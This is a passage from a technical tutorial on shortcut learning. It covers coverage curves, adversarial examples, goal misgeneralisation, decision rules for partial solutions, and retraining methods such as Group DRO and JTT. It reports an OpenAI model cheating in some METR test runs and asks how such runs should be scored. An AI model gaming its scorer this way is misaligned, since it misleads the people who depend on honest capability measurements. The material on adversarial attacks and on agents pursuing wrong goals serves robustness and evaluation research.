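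That last move has a proof depth of 1, because it follows directly from moves in the training data. A move has a depth of 2 if deriving it requires first deriving a move of depth 1, and so on. Detkov and Thomson held out moves spread almost evenly over depths 1 to 8 and measured how many the network recovered.

| Proof depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out moves recovered | 95% | 49% | 15% | 5% | chance |

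This network would score 95% on a test with only moves of depth 1, and about 20% on a test with equal numbers from all eight depths. If users' questions were 80% depth 1, 15% depth 2 and 5% depth 3, it would get 84% of them right. Publishing the network's accuracy at every depth lets users calculate its accuracy on their own mix of questions.

The curve also shows whether a repair has extended the method or only moved its limit. These results came from training on sequences of two moves with the state in between hidden. When that state was visible, the network did no better than chance at any depth. Training on sequences of four moves raised accuracy at depth 2 to 95%, but accuracy at the greatest depths levelled off at roughly 20%. A test that stopped at depth 2 would have made this look like a complete solution. A developer who stopped training early would also have measured a much shorter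 reach, because with four-move sequences the network took 26,000 steps to reach half its final accuracy at depth 1 and 236,000 at depth 4.

A test that varies only one factor, such as depth, may miss other kinds of difficulty. In worlds where repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start, the networks failed even at depth 1. In family trees, recovery of parent and child relations was 99% when every parent had one child, but fell to 63% when parents had a 10% chance of a second child. Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned language models on family relations from Wikidata and saw some of the same strengths and failures, but they measured performance across the full range of depths only in the artificial worlds.

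### What counts as a success

A coverage curve also depends on the scoring rule. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, summarises such a curve by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated in some runs, METR gave a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR discards those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR called none of these figures robust.

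In an invented example, 100 attempts at tasks of one length produce 40 honest successes, 30 cheating runs and 30 failures. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon, the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, is therefore shorter than this length under the first rule and longer under the other two. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of rule can move the horizon a long way.

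Cheating is a shortcut, since it satisfies the scorer without doing the task. If it counts as success, the result measures how often a model can satisfy the scorer. Discarding the runs with cheating is reasonable only if the model would otherwise have succeeded on them as often as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Counting cheating as failure is best for someone who needs the work done, though it may underrate a model that could have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Developers should choose the rule before they run the test, and also publish the results under the other rules when they differ this much.

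## Deciding whether a partial solution is a defect

Two developers can agree on how a network works and how often it fails, and still disagree about whether the failure is a defect. They may be judging the network by different standards: the rule its makers intended, the patterns in its data, the job someone wants it to do, or the best a network of its size could do.

### Any departure from the intended rule

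Geirhos and colleagues write that shortcut learning is clearly "to be avoided", mainly because it makes test scores misleading. They describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart slightly different colours, although rats have only rudimentary colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The rats' scores were accurate, but the conclusion that rats can tell those colours apart was wrong. In the same way, a high score on Waterbirds suggests that a network recognises birds, even if it only recognises water.

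One reply is that this depends on what the score is for. Someone who only wanted the rats to get through the maze wouldn't mind that they followed the smell of the paint, as long as the smell lasted. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Their standard also doesn't help a developer set priorities, because nearly every trained network departs from the intended rule somewhere. It works best for benchmarks and published claims, where people use the score as evidence of an ability.

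### Predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that some apparent errors come from human expectations. Adversarial examples are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. The paper argues that these changes act on real patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people can't see, whereas earlier work mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations. Ordinary training rewards any predictive pattern and doesn't favor the features people use to recognize an animal, such as ears or a tail.

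They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

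A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people.

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Change the image slightly until a standard network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the changed image "cat", although people still see a dog.
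4. Train a new network on images made this way, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as always moving to the next class on the list.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
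| Changed images, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The fixed-rule result is more surprising because the visible object perfectly predicts the assigned label in that version. A network that learned only from visible objects would label every test image as the next class on the list and score 0%.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon", because people choose which changes to an image should not matter. These features would also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. When they trained five types of network on the fixed-rule images, the types that learned more from them were also more easily fooled by attacks designed for the original network.

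Some of the accuracy has other explanations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points in the random version to faint traces of robust features in the changed images. These traces are less likely to explain the fixed-rule result, because the robust features there point to the wrong class. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unchanged images that were all mislabelled, and it still generalised to the original test set. He regards the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from a model's errors. If so, the labels may pass on some of what the first network had learned, and the second network's accuracy is weaker evidence about what the small changes contain.

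Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which non-robust features are as useful as natural ones only if a network can learn good representations from them alone.

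Even if these features are real, relying on them may still be a defect. The metal token on the chest X-rays was also a real feature, and it predicted the label on new images from the same hospitals. A feature that predicts labels on new data is not just memorised noise, but it may still fail when the distribution shifts, including under an adversarial attack, where an opponent chooses the shift.

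### Attacks that use no such features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. He trained ten more networks $f_i$ on the same task as the target network $f$. He then searched for a small change that would make $f$ choose the wrong class $t$ while the other networks kept choosing the right class $y$, by minimising

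$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[L(f_i, x, y)].$$

These attacks fooled the target network about 99% of the time but almost never fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then used these attacks to repeat the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10. The table includes results for attacks limited in how much they could change each pixel and for attacks limited in the total size of the change.

| Attack | Fools a newly trained network | Retrained network gives the correct class | Retrained network gives the next class on the list |
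|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, per-pixel limit | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, per-pixel limit | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, total limit | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total limit | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned to recognise the visible object and give it the shifted label. They learned almost nothing that helped with the correct classes.

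Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They also pointed out that attacks that don't transfer and don't teach a network anything are what their explanation of transfer predicts. They added that networks trained on the fixed-rule images generalise better from the non-robust features than from the visible object. In Nakkiran's replication, this was true when the attack limited the total size of the perturbation but not when it limited the change to each pixel, so the result seems to depend on the attack.

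Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after a ResNet-18 fit 10,000 training images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on nearly all test images. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

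Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common the two kinds of attack are. For each successful attack on a ResNet-50, they measured how much the same change affected four networks trained from other random seeds. A score of 1 means the change affected them as much as swapping in an image of the target class, and a score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs can still be exploited at 8/255, as Nakkiran's attacks showed, but the standard search tends to find features when it is allowed changes large enough to alter them.

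A developer can easily check for bugs by applying random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to the attacked image. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, these transformations restored the original answer for 85.7% of attacks designed not to transfer and only 4.5% of standard ones.

### Artefacts and overlapping features

The choice between bugs and features may be too narrow. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that deep learning also needs a theory of artefacts. An artefact is produced by the instrument, like lens flare in a photograph. It can still be informative, since the flare helps show where the sun was. A pattern that only networks detect could be a regularity in the world that people have missed, or an artefact of how networks process images. Predictive success doesn't settle which it is. A developer who relies on an artefact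 needs to know when it will stop being informative.

Superposition, in which features share internal dimensions, could produce such artefacts. Suppose a network has to pick the class with the most evidence out of four, but has only two internal dimensions. It represents classes 1 and 3 as opposite directions along one dimension, and classes 2 and 4 the same way along the other. If $x_i$ is the evidence for class $i$, the score for class 1 is $x_1 - x_3$ and the score for class 2 is $x_2 - x_4$. With evidence of (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), the network correctly picks class 1. If an attacker adds 0.2 to the evidence for class 3, class 1 is still the right answer, but its score falls to 0.4 and the network picks class 2. The added evidence is a real feature of class 3, not class 2, and the error comes from how the network stores it.

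Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on tasks like this one. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the best attacks calculated from the networks' geometry (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97). When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the training data left the arrangement of features free, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

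The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the geometry of a vision transformer's final layer predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they reduced the final representation to two dimensions, but that network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

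Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, reduced both. In a ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, and not the reverse, because nobody has a method for changing the amount of superposition in a real network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

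### Unstable cues in use

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a very strict position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that when a task requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label on its own, because meaning depends on how words combine. They therefore consider any correlation between a single feature and the label spurious.

In an invented example, a model has to judge whether short reviews are positive, and every review is "good", "bad", "not good" or "not bad". If 10% of reviews contain "not", equally often with either word, a model that looks only for "good" or "bad" is 90% accurate but gets every negated review wrong. Gardner and colleagues would want a dataset in which half the reviews contain "not", so that neither "good" nor "not" alone predicts the label. The model would then score 50%, which correctly shows that it can't handle negation. But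 "good" clearly matters to the meaning of a review, so it seems odd to call its correlation with the label spurious.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label even if changing the feature would never change the label. A feature can also have no correlation with the label when changing it does matter, like "not" in the balanced reviews. Since almost every word in natural text will correlate with the label to some extent, Eisenstein concludes that developers need domain knowledge to identify the correlations that threaten robustness. The two positions serve different purposes, since balanced data is better for testing whether a model has learned to combine words, while a company sorting real reviews needs to know how often people actually write "not good".

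Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) go further in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, arguing that discarding unstable cues wastes information. They use predictions from stable features to work out how an unstable cue behaves in a new domain, without any labels from that domain. Suppose that a stable predictor is right 75% of the time in both classes, and that an unstable cue matches the true label in an unknown share $a$ of cases. If their errors are independent given the label, the two agree in a share

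$$0.75a + 0.25(1-a) = 0.25 + 0.5a$$

of cases. If they agree on 30% of the new images, $a$ must be 0.1. The cue has reversed, and a model that uses it the other way round will be right 90% of the time.

The independence condition is essential because if blurred images mislead both the stable predictor and the cue, the cue's accuracy can't be inferred from how often the two agree. The calculation also assumes that the stable predictor is still right 75% of the time in the new domain. A developer who can't check these assumptions would be safer using a small labelled sample from that domain.

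### Heuristics as economy or as a stage

One argument for partial solutions is that a network with limited capacity should use it for common cases. Superposition is an example of this trade-off. Gorton and Lewis point out that removing it to gain robustness would reduce the network's capacity. This could help explain why Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 was less accurate on unaltered images than their standard one (87.8% versus 94.1%).

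Ordinary training allocates a network's capacity by how much each example reduces the loss, which can differ greatly from how much an error matters to the user. But a shortage of capacity is often the wrong explanation for a partial solution. The networks that Shah and colleagues studied ignored complex features while a simpler one was available, but learned them perfectly once the simpler one was removed. A developer who suspects a shortage of capacity can check whether the same network learns the failing cases when it trains on more of them.

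Another defence is that heuristics are a stage of learning that more training will replace. This happened in the XOR simulations, where the network relied on the shortcut at first and later learned the full rule. But in Nakkiran's black and white squares example, more training turned a robust network into a fragile one, and in Pythia it did not replace the arithmetic heuristics. A developer can test the claim by plotting accuracy on the failing cases across checkpoints. If the curve has been flat for a long time while training accuracy is near 100%, there is little reason to expect more of the same training to help.

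### The world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent can't succeed at a wide enough range of long tasks without learning how its environment works. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent is given a goal, always sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal of depth $n$ is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem applies if the agent's chance of achieving each goal up to this depth is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

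The proof recovers the environment's rules from the agent's choices. In a simplified example, an action leads to a particular state 30% of the time, and reaching that state counts as a success. The agent must aim for either "at most $k$ successes in 100 attempts" or "more than $k$ successes", and its first move commits it to one. A competent agent will choose the first when $k$ is well above 30 and the second when $k$ is well below 30. The value of $k$ at which it switches reveals the probability, so the agent's policy must contain that information.

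If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate recovered from the agent, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.021, about twice the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about this rare event. Partial solutions often fail on rare events.

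This limits the defence of heuristics, because a collection of rules that works only in common situations can't meet the theorem's condition for long goals. But the theorem doesn't rule out storing the model as heuristics, since a large enough collection could jointly encode all the transitions.

The theorem also leaves several other things open.

- It covers only environments that the agent observes fully.
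- It shows that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.
- It exempts agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy of this kind reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. An image classifier, or a language model that has to add two numbers in one step, is closer to this kind of agent than to a planner.
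- It concerns new goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge, including which variables cause which. Distribution shift is a change of environment.

The theorem also defines a world model by what an agent's choices reveal, whereas Li and colleagues define it by a network's activations. A huge lookup table of good moves for every goal and situation could meet the theorem's definition, because its choices would reveal the transition probabilities, but it would fail Li and colleagues' definition.

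Conversely, failures on some goals do not show that an agent lacks a world model. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. Similarly, the taxi network stored the streets accurately and still made illegal moves.

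### Competence with the wrong goal

In the theorem, the agent is told what goal to pursue. Most trained agents have to infer the goal from their rewards, and they can infer the wrong one. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles and enemies. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

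They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills after the shift but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. The position of the coin is a shortcut, like the background in Waterbirds, but the agent's competence makes the failure potentially more harmful and harder to notice, because a developer who measured how many levels the agent finished would see nothing wrong.

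*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later found the same pattern outside video games, in a language model prompted to evaluate expressions by first asking the user for the values of the unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) connects the problem to training on average reward. If levels that distinguish the two goals are rare, an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still get close to the best possible average. The paper proves that an agent can't do this if training minimises its largest shortfall from the best possible reward on any level.

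Therefore, none of the usual justifications for a partial solution applies to goal misgeneralisation. The agent can reach the coin, and a better model of the level would only help it reach the wrong place. Whether the failure matters still depends on whether coins will ever be placed anywhere else.

### A decision procedure

The intended rule determines what a test score should mean, the debate about features helps identify the cause of an error, and the intended use determines how much the error matters. A developer who has found a failure can combine these positions by answering five questions.

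1. Is the failing input in scope? If the written rule excludes it, the developer should document the limit and, where possible, block such inputs. If the rule includes it, the failure is at least a departure that any published score should mention.
2. How often will it occur? The answer should come from the data the model will meet in use, since the test set may have different proportions. If someone gains from causing errors, a rare input can become common.
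3. What does an error cost, and who bears the cost? Errors that fall mostly on one group of patients or users may be unacceptable even if the total is small.
4. Does the model signal the failure? An error is cheaper if the model's confidence drops and a person checks the answer. A network that relies only on a cue gives no such signal, because its confidence depends on the cue and not on whether the cue is right. The taxi network's slips between intersections with the same exits are similarly hard to notice.
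5. What would a repair cost? This includes new data, computing time, testing and any accuracy lost on ordinary inputs.

For adversarial attacks, the measurements by Crawford and colleagues make the second and fifth questions concrete. Under attacks of 8/255, the standard network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 0.7%, and the adversarially trained network's fell from 87.8% to 61.6%. If a share $s$ of inputs are attacks of this strength, the adversarially trained network is more accurate overall when

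$$60.9\,s > 6.3\,(1-s), \qquad \text{so } s > 9.4\%.$$

A photo-sorting app will probably never face that many attacks, but a filter for banned images might, and each successful attack on the filter may also do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

### The break-even point

The same reasoning applies to a choice between a shortcut and a core rule. Suppose one network relies only on a cue that gives the right answer on a share $q$ of inputs, and another uses only core features and is 90% accurate everywhere. If all errors are equally bad, the cue-only network is better only when $q$ exceeds 0.90.

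Suppose the cue is right 95% of the time at familiar hospitals and 50% at new ones. If a share $s$ of patients come from new hospitals, the cue's overall accuracy is $q = 0.95 - 0.45s$. The cue-only network loses its advantage once more than 11% of patients come from new hospitals.

Errors rarely cost the same. If the average cue-only error costs $c_{\text{cue}}$ and the average core-rule error costs $c_{\text{core}}$, the cue-only network is better when

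$$(1-q)\,c_{\text{cue}} < 0.10\,c_{\text{core}}, \qquad \text{so } q > 1 - 0.10\,\frac{c_{\text{core}}}{c_{\text{cue}}}.$$

| Cost of a cue-only error relative to a core-rule error | Cue-only network is better while $q$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Half | 80% |
| Equal | 90% |
| Twice | 95% |
| Five times | 98% |

The classifier that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains can be more accurate than a core rule and still do more harm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and 50 of those already have a drain. A network that looks only for drains misses the other 50 and raises no false alarms, so it is 95% accurate. A core rule that is 90% accurate for both sick and healthy patients misses 10 and raises 90 false alarms. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the drain detector's errors do $50 \times 20 = 1{,}000$ units of harm and the core rule's do $10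 \times 20 + 90 = 290$. If all its errors were still misses, the drain detector would need to be about 98.6% accurate to do as little harm as the core rule.

Replacing it would save 710 units per 1,000 patients. A repair that cost as much as 5,000 false alarms would recover its cost after about 7,000 patients. This assumes that nothing flags the missed cases. If a separate check caught 40 of the 50 misses and also flagged 60 healthy patients, and each review cost as much as a false alarm, the total would fall to $10 \times 20 + 100 = 300$ units. The check would be nearly as good as the repair, and possibly much cheaper.

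The developer also needs a reliable estimate of $q$. If the cue is right on 92% of a sample of 400 inputs, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, so the true value could be on either side of 90%. The value of $q$ can also change after deployment, when a hospital buys new equipment or treats a different mix of patients. A developer who keeps a shortcut should therefore re-estimate $q$ regularly on newly labeled inputs, and decide in advance how low it can fall before the network must be replaced.

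## Retraining a network so that it stops relying on a shortcut

To stop a network from relying on a shortcut, a developer can retrain all or part of it. The choice of method depends mainly on what the developer knows about the training data. Some methods need a group label for every training example, such as the background of every Waterbirds image. Others need group labels for only a small sample, or data from several domains, and some need no extra labels. Methods that need less information rely on more assumptions about how the shortcut differs from the core feature.

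The best-known methods date from 2019 to 2022, when researchers tested them mostly on ResNet-50 and BERT. The scores from those tests help explain how each method works and fails, but they are too old to show which method to use today.

### Group labels for every example: reweighting

The simplest remedy gives every group the same total weight in the loss. With $N$ training examples in four groups, each example in a group of size $n_g$ gets the weight $N/(4n_g)$. On Waterbirds this gives:

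| Group | Images | Weight per image | Share of total weight before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 73.0% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 | 1.2% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 22.0% | 25% |

The background now matches the bird in exactly half of the weighted data. Predicting the bird from the background alone is therefore no better than guessing, so training no longer rewards the shortcut.

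But 56 images now carry a quarter of the total weight, and a large network can memorise 56 images. Once it has, their loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by 21.4 makes little difference. Weighting also reduces the effective number of examples. A standard estimate, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, gives about 650 for these 4,795 images. Discarding images until every group has 56 would avoid the large weights but leave only 224 images.

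If the network gets nearly all 56 training images of waterbirds on land right but does badly on new ones, giving those images a larger weight won't help. The developer needs more such images or stronger regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop the network from fitting every training example.

### Group labels for every example: Group DRO

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance, although some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test, adjusts the weights during training. It minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

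$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights sum to 1. At each step it draws an example from a group $g$, computes the loss $\ell$, and updates

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell,$$

where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. Between the two updates it rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 again. Suppose all four groups start at 0.25, the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for every other group. After ten examples from each group, the weight on waterbirds on land has grown to 0.67. As the network improves on that group, the weight stops growing and other groups can catch up.

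Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting. If a network fits every training example, the highest group loss is near zero, whichever features the network uses. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO helped much more once they kept the network from fitting every example, either with a weight penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size or by stopping after one pass through the data. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

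| Training settings | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, long training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ERM worse on rare examples. A network that can't fit every example has to get some wrong, and under ERM these are the rare ones, because they add little to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this because it minimises the highest loss of any group, and concentrating the errors in the rare group would make that group's loss the highest.

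Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, so that training gives small groups more weight. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$, the adjustment was too large, and accuracy rose on the small groups but fell on the large ones.

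Group DRO's advantage over plain reweighting is less certain. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation for both, Group DRO scored 91.4% on the worst Waterbirds group and reweighting scored 88.0%. On the worst CelebA group, the scores were 88.9% and 83.3%. Both gaps are at most about twice their standard error, which would be larger if it included variation between training runs. Group DRO also had an extra setting to tune, $C$. The gap was clear on MultiNLI, a language inference dataset where negation words are the shortcut. Group DRO scored 77.7% on the worst group, while reweighting scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%.

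In theory, the two methods can also differ however well they are tuned. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters, some set of fixed weights gives the Group DRO solution. For other losses, such as those of neural networks, there may be no such weights. In their counterexample with two data points, Group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

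Both methods assume that the developer has labelled the right attribute, though the label need not be exact. In a test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the exact labels and 37.8% with ERM. Wearing lipstick is closely correlated with gender in celebrity photographs, so this result doesn't show that a loosely related label would work.

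### Group labels for a small sample: last-layer retraining

Labelling every training example is often too expensive, but a developer may be able to label a few hundred. Kirichenko and colleagues use such a sample to retrain only the network's final layer.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the final layer.
3. Collect a small dataset in which the cue is unrelated to the label, for example with equally many images from each group.
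4. Fit a new final layer to the frozen network's activations on that dataset.

The Waterbirds validation set could supply 133 images from each group, or 532 in total. The final layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 activations as input, so a new one could still memorise 532 images and needs a penalty on its weights. Fitting one layer takes very little computing time, so retraining the final layer is a sensible remedy to try first.

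Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has learned the core feature and that the problem is only that the final layer gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on grey backgrounds support this for Waterbirds, but in Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments on the same dataset, a final layer trained on clean data removed only about two thirds of the extra error caused by skewed training. The other third came from the earlier layers, which last-layer retraining can't change.

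Some networks may have no usable core feature to recover, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for cars and trucks in a network trained from scratch. Starting from pretrained weights probably makes it more likely that a network has learned core features, because it can already recognise many objects before it sees the shortcut. It is therefore best to treat the claim that core features are "learned but outweighed" as a hypothesis about a particular network.

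Last-layer retraining also tests whether the earlier layers already represent the core feature well enough. If the new layer does well on held-out images from every group, no further retraining is needed. If it fits the small balanced dataset but does badly on held-out images from the worst group, it may have memorised that dataset. If a stronger penalty and more labelled images don't help, the core feature is probably missing or too weak, and the developer has to retrain the earlier layers.

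### Group labels for a small sample: Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the labelled sample only to choose the training settings. Its method, JTT, finds likely exceptions to the shortcut from the network's mistakes.

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong. This list is the error set.
3. Train a new network on the same data, with each example in the error set repeated $\lambda$ times.
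4. Repeat with other settings, and keep the network with the best worst-group accuracy on the labelled sample.

JTT relies on the first network learning the shortcut before the exceptions. If that network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the error set becomes empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes and worse outside that range.

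| Dataset | ERM, worst group | JTT, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. Liu and colleagues note that on CivilComments, simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels did about as well as Group DRO.

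The error set is a less precise list of exceptions than these scores suggest. On Waterbirds it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. The reported proportions imply roughly 257 images, with about 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. More than half are waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network missed them because waterbirds are rare in the training data. JTT therefore works partly by balancing the classes, and this seems to matter, because removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%.

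These counts also show why $\lambda$ needs careful tuning. The table shows how well the background predicts the bird after repeating the error set.

| Times each error-set image appears | Land images that show waterbirds | Water images that show waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 2% | 85% |
| 50 | 40% | 68% |
| 500 | 82% | 67% |

Repeating the images 50 times makes the background much less informative, but repeating them 500 times creates the opposite shortcut, where a land background predicts a waterbird. Liu and colleagues found that the proportions of the groups in the error set mattered much more than the particular images. When they swapped each image for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

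JTT loses most of its benefit when its settings are chosen without group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below the ERM scores in the table above, although they had tuned ERM on worst-group accuracy. They report reaching 86.9% on Waterbirds with a group-labelled validation set of only 119 images. That set has about 13 waterbirds on each background, so an accuracy of 87% measured on either of those groups would have a margin of error of roughly 18 points. The good result may therefore have been luck. With half as many images, the score was 76.0%.

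JTT also can't distinguish an exception from a wrong label. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) tested it on coloured digits with a quarter of the labels wrong. When colour carried no information about the label, ERM scored 74.4% and JTT only 55.3%, probably because JTT repeated the mislabelled images. When colour matched the label in every training image, JTT had no exceptions to find and scored 0% once the colours were reversed. A developer should therefore look through the error set before the second round of training and, if most of it is mislabelled, correct the labels first.

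### Data from several domains: invariant risk minimisation

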